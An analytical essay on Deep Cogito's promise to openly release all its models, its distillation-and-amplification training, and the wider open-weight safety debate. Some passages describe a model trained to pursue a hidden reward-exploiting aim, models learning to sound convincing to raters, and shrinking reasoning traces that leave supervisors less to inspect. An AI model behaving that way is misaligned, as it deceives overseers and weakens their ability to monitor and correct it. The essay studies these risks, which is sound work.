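# Drishan Arora and Deep Cogito's promise to release all their models openly

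## What Deep Cogito promised and what it has released

Deep Cogito is a San Francisco company that develops large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its stated goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. In 2025 it promised to openly release every model it creates. Drishan Arora, the chief executive, founded the company with Dhruv Malhotra in June 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito releases open-source language models that outperform Llama* (2025). Malhotra had been a product manager at Google's DeepMind laboratory, and Arora had been a senior software engineer at Google. Arora says he led the language modelling for Google's generative search product, VentureBeat reported at the launch.

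The company has had little money by the standards of its field. The venture capital firm Benchmark led a seed round of $13 million that closed in November 2024, and VentureBeat reported that Benchmark's Eric Vishria then joined the board. On 26 August 2026 the company announced a further $43 million from a group led by TQ Ventures, which took the total past $56 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026). Recursive Superintelligence, a competitor with a similar aim, had raised $650 million that May. (SiliconANGLE's 2026 story gives the co-founder's name as Dhruv Malrana. This is almost certainly a slip, since a securities filing of April 2026, reproduced in Innolope's *Deep Cogito Inc*, still has Dhruv Malhotra as a director.)

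### Weights, base models and the training loop

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and modify it with further training. Developers usually make a model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, which produces a base model that writes fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions or decline requests. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons, behaves and refuses requests. The first stage costs far more than the second, and Deep Cogito has skipped it by building all its releases on base models that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had already published.

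An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also includes what an outsider would need to study and rebuild the model, above all the training code and either the data or a full account of it. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", and Deep Cogito has done so in most of its statements.

Deep Cogito's post-training method is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which repeats two steps. In the amplification step, the model uses extra computation to reach better answers than it would give immediately. It may write out its reasoning, check its work, or compare several answers. In the distillation step, the developers train the model to give those better answers directly. For example, a model might get 17 × 24 right one time in three when it has to answer immediately. If it can write out its working and make twenty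 attempts, its most common answer might be 408, which is correct. Training the model on that answer and thousands like it makes it more likely to solve such problems without writing out its working. In the next round, the same extra computation lets it solve harder problems.

The loop is attractive because nobody smarter than the model has to supply the answers. Deep Cogito argued in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) that a model trained on a teacher's output is limited by the teacher's ability, whereas IDA is limited by computing power and the quality of the loop itself. If the company is right, its promise to release all its models openly would extend to models that surpass human ability.

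Deep Cogito has reported benchmark scores above those of other developers' models of the same size, which is good evidence that its post-training method is effective. It has not published results from successive rounds of the IDA loop, each building on the last. The company also describes IDA as an alignment strategy, a way to keep a system's behaviour in line with what people intend, but its launch posts contain no measurement of alignment.

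### The releases

Deep Cogito released Cogito v1 on 8 April 2025 in five sizes: 3, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It started from Meta's Llama models for some sizes and Alibaba's Qwen models for others, and the licence depends on the parent model. The smallest model is under Meta's Llama 3.2 Community License, according to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *cogito-v1-preview-llama-3B*. The 14-billion model is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to its page, *cogito-v1-preview-qwen-14B*, so VentureBeat was wrong to report at the time that the whole family came under Llama terms.

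Those terms allow commercial use, but a business with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate licence from Meta, as VentureBeat explained. Very few companies are near that size, so the practical effect is small. But Deep Cogito cannot waive the limit, because these models are built on Meta's weights.

Four larger models followed on 31 July 2025 under the name Cogito v2. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) listed them by their full names, which show Llama parents for the 70, 109 and 405-billion models and a DeepSeek parent for the largest, at 671 billion. VentureBeat called the set "open-ish", with good reason:

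- The 671-billion model is the freest of the four. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 preview* page gives the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and names the parent as DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.
- The 109-billion model descends from Llama 4 Scout, according to OpenRouter's *Cogito V2 Preview Llama 109B*, and a compressed copy that a third party made of it carries Meta's Llama 4 licence. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of what AI developers disclose, notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, does not recognise that licence as open.
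- For the 405-billion model the parent is presumably Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), which Meta distributes under its Llama 3.1 Community License to people who agree to share their contact details.

The company's most quoted number came with this release. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) put the cost of training "all 8 Cogito models" at under $3.5 million, including data generation and more than a thousand training experiments. (There were nine releases by then, but only eight sizes, since the 70-billion-parameter model appeared twice.) VentureBeat compared this with the $100 million or more that some of OpenAI's leading models reportedly cost. The comparison favors Deep Cogito because its figure covers post-training, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had paid for the base models. The figure does show how cheaply a small team can turn published weights into a competitive model.

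The latest release is Cogito v2.1, a single model of 671 billion parameters, dated 19 November 2025. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) calls it "the best open-weight LLM by a US company", an awkward label for a model built on one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The post describes the original model only as DeepSeek's open-licensed base model from November 2024. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek* identifies this as a model called R1-Lite, because DeepSeek-V3-Base did not appear until December. V3-Base is much more likely, since Deep Cogito wrote that it took the same approach as for v2, and its v2 page names V3-Base.

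The licence for v2.1 is again MIT, so the main barrier to using it is hardware. At full precision, the weights take up about 1.3 terabytes and need at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to the model card as reproduced in Unsloth's *cogito 671b v2.1 GGUF*. Unsloth, a separate company, has published compressed versions that run on less hardware. No provider on OpenRouter has served the older 109-billion-parameter model since February 2026, but anyone who kept a copy of the weights can still run it.

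In August 2026 v2.1 was still the newest Cogito model, and Deep Cogito appears to have released no others by early December. In April 2025 the company wrote that its next release would include updated versions of every size from 3 to 70 billion parameters, but only the 70-billion model got one.

The weights are nearly all that Deep Cogito has published. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* entry, which covers v2.1, records no source for the post-training data, no research paper, and a code repository that contains no training code. The public knows little about DeepSeek's pretraining data beyond its quantity, 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinese and English. The entry is careless in places and describes the company as Snowflake, a different firm. But Deep Cogito's own organisation page on Hugging Face also listed no public datasets in June 2026. An outsider can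 therefore run, probe and retrain a Cogito model but could not rebuild one or check what went into its post-training. By the strict definition these are open-weight models, and Deep Cogito has never fully met its 2025 promise of "open source".

### How the wording changed

The promise first appeared near the end of the v1 post: "All models will be open source." The sentence comes straight after a paragraph about the next batch of models, so it could refer only to that batch. The same day, VentureBeat quoted a broader version from the company, "All models we create will be open sourced", and contrasted it with the company's pursuit of AI smarter than all humans.

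The v2 post in July ruled out the cautious reading. Deep Cogito wrote that it planned to build superintelligence by improving on its results step by step, and in the next sentence it repeated its promise about all models "we create". Later in the post, after describing stronger versions to come, it added that "as before" all models would be open source. It made no exceptions and set no capability threshold. It also set no deadline, so the promise would allow any delay between finishing a model and publishing it.

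Deep Cogito's promise to release all its models is most sensibly read as covering finished models that the company puts to use, and by that standard its record through 2025 was good. The promise was never literally true, because more than a thousand training experiments must have produced many models that nobody outside the company has seen.

The v2.1 post uses the more exact term "open-weight" and does not repeat the promise or make any other commitment about later models. On its own, this is weak evidence that Deep Cogito has changed its mind, because the post is a short product announcement with no section on future plans. In the same month, the company's careers page still described it as "dedicated to developing open source general superintelligence". The mission statement on its Hugging Face page in June 2026 does not mention openness, but this does not indicate a retreat, because the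 statement repeats almost word for word a passage from April 2025, when the promise was new.

A more substantial change is in how the company earns money. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Deep Cogito sells a platform on which businesses develop custom AI models using their internal data. One user is Zscaler, a cybersecurity company that invested in the latest round. Techzine's *Zscaler optimizes zero trust for agentic AI security* reported that Zscaler had already named Deep Cogito as a partner in its own security initiative. The new funding is to expand this enterprise business, enlarge the research team and pay for new open-source models, though SiliconANGLE's account of the plan does not say that all of the company's new models will be open.

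Neither the company nor the press coverage has made clear who owns the custom models, and none of them is among the public Cogito releases. Few customers would agree to a public release, because a model trained on a firm's private records can reproduce parts of those records.

Whether the promise still stands depends largely on how the customer models are classed. If the promise applied only to the Cogito family, Deep Cogito has kept it. The reported description slightly supports this reading, since it has the businesses, not Deep Cogito, developing the customer models. But the promise covers "all models we create", with no exception for paid work. If Deep Cogito's staff do the training, or if the company keeps rights in the resulting models, then it now makes models that it does not release, and it has narrowed the promise without announcing it. The contracts that would settle the matter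 are private.

It is harder to argue that the promise has lapsed altogether. Deep Cogito has not withdrawn it, and the company released v2.1 after making it and reportedly plans more open models. The evidence for a lapse is that no launch post has repeated the commitment since July 2025 and no new model has arrived to show whether it holds. The promise is probably best described as a general commitment that has shrunk in practice to one product line. For the question of superintelligence, the customer models matter less than whether the company releases its strongest general-purpose models, and it appears to have published each of those so far.

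Deep Cogito has not yet faced a hard choice about whether to release a model. The company judged its best model of July 2025 to be somewhat weaker than the leading closed models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, so withholding it would have deprived the public of little.

### What the company has published about risk

None of the three launch posts reports testing for misuse. Deep Cogito published scores for mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools, along with the average length of the models' answers. It published nothing on whether the models help with cyberattacks or weapons, how often they refuse harmful requests, or how they behave after someone else retrains them. The posts also set no conditions under which the company would withhold a model. The Hugging Face pages for the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter v1 models and for v2.1 omit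 this information too, and consist mostly of instructions for use.

The company may have run such tests privately. Its v2.1 post mentions "multiple internal and external evaluations" without describing them. The results would be useful because Deep Cogito built v1 and its 671-billion-parameter models from base versions of models by Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those companies do much of their refusal training later, on the chat versions, to teach the models to decline harmful requests. Any tendency these Cogito models have to refuse such requests must therefore come mainly from Deep Cogito's own post-training, which the company says was aimed at coding, science, following instructions and "general helpfulness".

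Deep Cogito's posts come closest to the subject in the v2 announcement, which says the company will need techniques to "reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans". This refers to supervision while Deep Cogito is training a model and does not cover what happens once other people have the weights.

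## Arora's argument that superhuman AI must be open to inspection

Arora has said very little in public about why he wants AI models to be open, and there seems to be no interview or post in which he makes the case himself. VentureBeat's two launch reports quote him on the models' strength and the brevity of their reasoning, and Deep Cogito promises openness in its launch posts without giving a reason.

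The fullest account is second-hand. It comes from Aditya Agarwal of South Park Commons, a San Francisco investment firm and founder community that has backed the company since 2024. On the day of the August 2026 funding announcement, Agarwal (2026), in *The future of post-training*, explained why the firm had invested and summarised Arora's reasoning in three sentences. He presents the first as Arora's argument, but the other two could partly be his own gloss. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

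1. Developers align today's models largely by having people judge what the models produce.
2. Once models are much smarter than the people supervising them, that training will carry over to new situations in ways nobody can inspect.
3. It therefore matters a great deal whether frontier models, the most capable of their time, are open and inspectable.
4. It also matters where companies build them.

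The first half fits the v2 post's remark about supervising systems much smarter than humans, but that post drew no conclusion about openness. Neither source explains why inspection would require releasing every model to everyone.

### Supervising a model smarter than its supervisors

The worry about human judgement is reasonable. In the usual method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. If the raters cannot tell a correct argument from a subtly wrong one, training rewards whichever looks better, and a model that has learned only to sound convincing would get the same scores as one that has learned to be correct.

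Humans may still be able to oversee a superhuman model to some extent, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a computer can check some kinds of answer, such as formal proofs. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a weak model standing in for the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, which was much better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. The experiment gives little evidence about models that have some reason to mislead their supervisors. Human supervision probably gets less reliable as models get further ahead of people, and nobody knows how quickly.

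Deep Cogito's own method makes the problem more pressing, because the company presents IDA as a way to exceed the limits of human overseers. Paul Christiano, the researcher who first proposed IDA, imagined a person working with many copies of the model, so that human judgement remained part of the process. None of the amplification techniques Deep Cogito lists needs a person. If the method works as the company hopes, it will produce the kind of system that worries Arora.

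### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Arora's argument makes more sense if it means that nobody can tell from a superhuman model's answers how it will behave, but that someone might be able to tell from its internals. Taken literally, the argument undermines itself, because publishing a model will not help if nobody can inspect how it will behave. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares auditing a model through queries alone to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

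Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which tests each kind of access allows. Someone who holds the weights can do several things that a paying user of a hosted model mostly cannot:

- They can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the output, and use this to find prompts that make the model fail. A paying user has to search by trial and error.
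- They can read and change the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Interpretability research, which tries to explain behaviour from a model's internal workings, depends on this.
- They can retrain the model to bring out abilities it has but does not normally show.
- They can study the model without the filters that a hosting company puts around it.

Some hosts narrow the difference by selling fine-tuning or returning the probabilities of individual words. But a person with their own copy can also test the model in private. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows an auditor's questions can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

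It is less clear how much interpretability can establish. The best evidence for Arora's position may be an experiment at Anthropic, which Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the aim, while the fourth, which had neither, failed.

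Auditing a superintelligence would be much harder. In this test, the researchers had planted the flaw, and the model was no smarter than the people examining it. The winning teams also had the training data, so the result does not show that the weights alone would have been enough. Finding a flaw is also easier than showing that there is none. Current methods can sometimes identify what a model knows or which internal features drive a particular answer, but they cannot produce a full list of its goals or guarantee its behaviour in untested situations.

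Deep Cogito's training method probably makes internal inspection more important. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a supervisor can read it for signs of error or deceit. Deep Cogito trains its models to need less of this working, and reported that its largest v2 model used 60% shorter reasoning chains than DeepSeek's R1. In a chart that The Decoder reproduced, v2.1 used 4,894 tokens per benchmark question and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 9,178. If a model does internally what it used to write out, a supervisor has less to read. This is an inference, and Deep Cogito has published no test of it. Some of the missing text may also have been repetition.

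### What the weights leave out

In November 2025, the same month Cogito v2.1 came out, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 family of models. It published the final weights along with the training data, the training code and intermediate versions of the models. An outsider who finds odd behaviour in Olmo 3 can search the data for its source, check when it appeared during training, and retrain the model without the suspect material. An outsider who finds odd behaviour in Cogito has little means of tracing its source.

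For example, Deep Cogito wrote in a footnote to its v1 post that it had removed benchmark questions from its training data by string matching, which means deleting text that matches the questions. This method can miss reworded questions. Anyone can search Olmo 3's data for reworded questions, but they have to take Deep Cogito's word that its filter worked.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Deep Cogito. It cannot publish DeepSeek's pretraining data, which DeepSeek has not released. The most inspectable models are also not the most capable ones. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of v2.1's 671 billion. But Deep Cogito could publish its own post-training data and the code for its IDA loop, so it is much less open than Arora's argument implies it should be. By his reasoning, that data and code would be especially valuable, because the loop is where training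 is supposed to go beyond what people can judge.

### Public release or chosen auditors

A developer could allow nearly all of this inspection without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any process on a model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. They say this allows every test that having the weights would, including retraining the model.

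In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The highest gives evaluators full access to a model's internals and comprehensive information about how the developer trained it. The paper suggests protecting the developer's secrets with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. An auditor with the highest level of access would know more about a model than anyone can learn from a public Cogito release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a compromise for frontier models that exceed set safety thresholds, in which only credentialed researchers could download them.

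Auditors get far less than this in practice. Charnock and colleagues found that most can only query a model and read its output. They also found that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR (2026), another independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. But METR worked through OpenAI's interface and under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. Apollo Research (2026) pointed out in May that such access is also largely voluntary.

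Outside testing is starting to improve. In August, an outside group, AVERI, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The team behind the test wrote that developers almost never give evaluators their models' weights. Even in this pilot, the auditors had to trust Google for part of the process.

An advantage of public release is that nobody chooses who inspects the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that it extends oversight to regulators, civil society and researchers whom a developer might never invite. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. But few people have the hardware to run v2.1 at full precision, and nobody is obliged to inspect it. None of Deep Cogito's launch posts cites an outsider's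 study of its models' internals.

Arora's argument therefore strongly supports giving independent people deep access to frontier models, but its support for giving everyone that access is much weaker. The case for public release is helped by current auditing practice. As long as developers choose their auditors and withhold the weights from them, publication is the main way for a critic to examine a model without the developer's permission. If governments required deep access for independent auditors, much of the inspection-based argument for public release would disappear.

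### Whether unverifiable alignment is a reason to release

If nobody can establish whether a superhuman model is aligned, that is a reason to have more people examine it, but also a reason not to distribute copies that nobody can recall.

The case for release is strongest when the developer will sell access to the model anyway, because the public is then exposed to the model's flaws whether or not outsiders can study them. Tse and colleagues did not include loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, in their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they saw no substantial evidence that release worsens it. The available evidence comes from models much weaker than the superhuman AI Arora has in mind, so it offers limited reassurance about such a system.

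Timing is an argument against release, because publishing a model gives it to inspectors and everyone else on the same day, while useful inspection could take months. Letting auditors examine the model first, and publishing it only if they find nothing alarming, would keep most of the benefit. If inspection could never show whether the model was safe, Arora's premises would be a reason not to deploy it at all, whether its weights were open or closed.

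### An American model on a Chinese base

Agarwal does not explain why it matters where frontier models are built, but competition with China is the likely context. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

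Cogito v2.1 is hard to place in that contest because it was built on a DeepSeek base. Deep Cogito disclosed the base only in a footnote. The Decoder's headline put the company's slogan about the best US open-weight model in quotation marks and called v2.1 "a finetuned Deepseek model". The American models that v2.1 reportedly beat include GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI trained itself. The slogan is accurate in that Deep Cogito is American, but a reader could easily think the whole model was too.

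Agarwal defends Deep Cogito by saying that it "forks" models, as companies have done with open-source databases and operating systems, and that post-training is now the real frontier. He adds that the company continued to pretrain Llama before doing any alignment work. For v2.1, however, Deep Cogito mentions only post-training in its footnote.

This defence has some merit, because post-training strongly affects how a model behaves and how useful it is. But Agarwal also writes that the intelligence is already "sitting there in the weights" of the base models and has yet to be drawn out. If so, DeepSeek supplied most of the intelligence in v2.1. The comparison with software is also weak, because a company that forks a database can read the source code it inherits, while Deep Cogito has never seen the data used to train the weights it inherited.

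Whether the Chinese base is a problem depends on the concern. v2.1 is fairly safe from a foreign company cutting off access, since DeepSeek cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded under a permissive licence. Those who worry about depending on Chinese laboratories for future models can point to v2.1 as an example, and four of the five families of base model that Agarwal lists as interchangeable commodities are Chinese. Post-training in San Francisco may also not have removed any hidden flaws or biases in the base model.

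The worry about hidden flaws also exposes a tension in Arora's argument. A model's origin matters most when inspection is unreliable and people have to trust the maker. If outsiders could fully inspect the model themselves, its origin would matter much less.

### Openness as proof of skill

Agarwal writes that the team "is not building open models as a distribution strategy", meaning that it does not give models away to win users. He also explains how the company won Zscaler as a customer, before Zscaler invested. Zscaler wanted its own products and metrics trained into a model's weights, and he says Deep Cogito could do this because it had spent two years "proving it in public with models anyone could download and check".

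A company can believe in openness and also benefit from it. A free model with good scores is excellent advertising for a small firm that sells post-training. None of the parent models' licences required Deep Cogito to publish its versions, so releasing them openly was its own choice.

Deep Cogito's releases are better evidence of its motives than Agarwal's account. It has published weights and benchmark scores but kept its training recipe private, as a company would if it mainly wanted to show its skill. If it mainly wanted outsiders to check its alignment work, it would also release post-training data, training code and safety tests. Arora may still be sincere, since a small team may not have had time to prepare the rest. But commercial interest explains the company's record at least as well as the inspection argument does, and the commercial reason for openness could fade once Deep Cogito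 has enough customers or a model too valuable to give away.

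## The case for withholding the most capable models

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards and, as a last resort, switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, other people can copy the model, modify it and run it on private machines, and the company can't recall or change those copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that publishing models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

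Few people object to publishing a weak model on these grounds. The objection gets stronger as models improve, because users can do more harm with them and the developer still cannot undo a mistaken release.

### The worry about a fast takeoff

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early version of this case in a January 2016 email, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch (quoted in Willison, 2024). He imagined a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that happened and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, he argued, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal.

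The argument depends on both suppositions. If progress is gradual, other people have time to respond to a reckless developer, and if safety takes no extra effort, such a developer has little reason to skip it. Sutskever also thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, because it helped with recruitment.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but he worried about the period around the arrival of advanced AI, when openness about code and science could keep competitors close together. A developer with a year's lead can use some of that time to work on safety, but one with rivals just behind may be overtaken if it pauses. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques was probably good in both periods.

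Deep Cogito keeps its training methods private, so it already withholds some of what worried Sutskever. This offers limited protection if the company publishes a very capable model, since anyone with enough hardware can continue training the weights without knowing how Deep Cogito produced them.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

Meta's Llama models, on which Deep Cogito built many of its own, made Meta the best-known American supporter of open weights. But on 30 July 2025, the day before Deep Cogito repeated its promise, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

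In April 2026, Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, proprietary, though it hoped to open later versions (Quartz, 2026). Zuckerberg announced a partial return to open releases on 10 August in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which promised "some open source models". On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that can run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

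A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. Meta gave it extra safety training and tested it for the most severe risks before publishing the weights, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But Meta acknowledged that it was less capable than Muse Wonder, introduced three days earlier, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). Meta now publishes strong models but keeps its best one closed, which Deep Cogito could not do without breaking its promise.

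Safety may not be Meta's only reason. Artzi (2026) argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest drives every side of this debate. Free models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models on its chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, still accepts that the safety concerns have some merit.

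### What government tests have found

Most of the recent public evidence from governments concerns cyberattacks. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. In its July 2026 analysis, the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was only 4 to 7 months behind. The safeguards on the open models barely slowed the testers. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with comparable closed models, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

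Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attempts, and in one of the ten it finished the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

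These results show what a model could do for an attacker, but they do not record actual attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers, such as biological weapons. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary criminal would face those safeguards, so the gap in usefulness between Kimi K3 and the best closed models may be smaller than the scores suggest.

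### The open letter's reply

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). By August more than 250 had signed, according to Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026). The new signatories included OpenAI, Google and two of Deep Cogito's investors, Zscaler and Atreides Management. Deep Cogito was not on the list, but many companies never sign such letters, so its absence is not evidence of its view.

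The signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They have two main replies:

- Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses first.
- Closed models are not inherently safe. Attackers can breach them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If society relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure.

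Events that month gave the second reply some support. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, so keeping their weights private had not prevented a serious incident. Zuckerberg later cited Hugging Face as a company that relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities.

The first reply is a good argument for giving defenders access to strong models, but defenders do not always need the weights, and the best hosted models are more capable than the open ones. Weights help most when a defender cannot send private data to another company, or when a hosted model refuses legitimate security work.

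The argument also works better for software than for biology. Engineers can repair a program in days, but a new vaccine takes much longer, and people remain vulnerable in the meantime. In response, Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous physical materials, speeding up the development of treatments and changing strategy if harmful cases emerge. Changing strategy would come too late for models already released openly, because Meta could tighten its rules for the next release but could not withdraw the previous one.

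### Concentration of power

Withholding models also leaves more power with the companies that own them. Zuckerberg gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. He argues that if only one person had one, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is that leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

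Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general version of the argument in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025). He sees openness as a simple, easily understood guard against concentrated wealth and power. He doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist, and points to the Soviet Union, which ran a large bioweapons programme despite having signed the treaty against them.

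This is a strong argument against a laboratory that keeps its best model secret. It is weaker against one that sells access, since the public can use the model too, although the company can still change it or cut people off. Open weights remove that dependence but do not supply computing power, and a person running one copy of a superintelligence would be a poor check on a company running a million. Zuckerberg himself warns that a self-improving system on a fraction of the world's computers could have more effective intelligence than everyone else combined.

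A deeper objection is that sharing a model gives people power only if they can control it. The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something so much more capable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Buterin supports openness, but superintelligent AI is among the few technologies he would not push forward, along with weapons and research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

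### Marginal risk and the lag

The best defence of most open releases is that they change very little. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. They also found that, for many kinds of misuse, existing research was too thin to establish the size of that added harm.

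Suppose a closed model first becomes capable of a damaging kind of attack on 1 January, and open models catch up four months later, on 1 May. If a small company finishes a model with the same ability on 1 March, withholding the weights would protect the public for at most two months. If each month of open availability leads to ten extra attacks, publishing in March adds about twenty. If the company finishes an equally dangerous model in June instead, publishing it adds almost none, because attackers already have an equivalent.

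If open models trail closed ones by L months, a company that is not ahead of the best closed models gains at most L months of protection by withholding its weights. It gains less if a rival open model is about to appear, and nothing if one already exists.

Estimates of L vary with what researchers measure:

- **General ability:** The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete.
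- **The latest models:** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.
- **Cyberattacks:** Epoch AI's estimate in October 2026 was six to seven months.

Some estimates of the lag are higher. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Open models may therefore be further behind than public benchmarks suggest, perhaps because developers can train models to do well on public questions.

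By this standard, Deep Cogito's release of v2.1 in November 2025 is easy to defend. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at the time, on 6 November, 13 days earlier. DeepSeek released a new open model on 1 December. An attacker could almost certainly have found a model about as useful elsewhere, so withholding v2.1 would have protected very few people.

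A weakness of this defence is that every follower can use it, and together the followers determine the lag, L. The lag stays short if Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Meta each publish because the others will, but it would grow if they all waited. Marginal risk is therefore a fair test of one small company's decision but a poor guide for the whole industry.

### Why the defence would not cover a superintelligence

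If Deep Cogito built the first superintelligence, it could not argue that attackers already had an equivalent, so nearly all the risk from publishing the model would be marginal risk. Defenders would have had no time to prepare with a closed model of similar ability. A model that could improve itself might also get so far ahead that rivals would need much longer than today's few months to catch up, in which case withholding it could delay attackers' access to such a model by years.

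Deep Cogito, with little money and no base model of its own, is very unlikely to be the first to develop superintelligence. More realistically, a larger laboratory could develop one and keep it closed, and Deep Cogito could later produce the first open one. Withholding it would again gain at most L months, but those months would matter far more than they did for v2.1. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and an early open release would take that time away.

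The concentration argument would be strongest here, since one company might otherwise hold the only superintelligence. But giving several governments and independent institutions access would address much of that concern without giving everyone a copy. Buterin's doubts about gatekeepers are a reason to have several with competing interests, but they do not make an irreversible release to everyone the safer choice.

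### Release after tests or a delay

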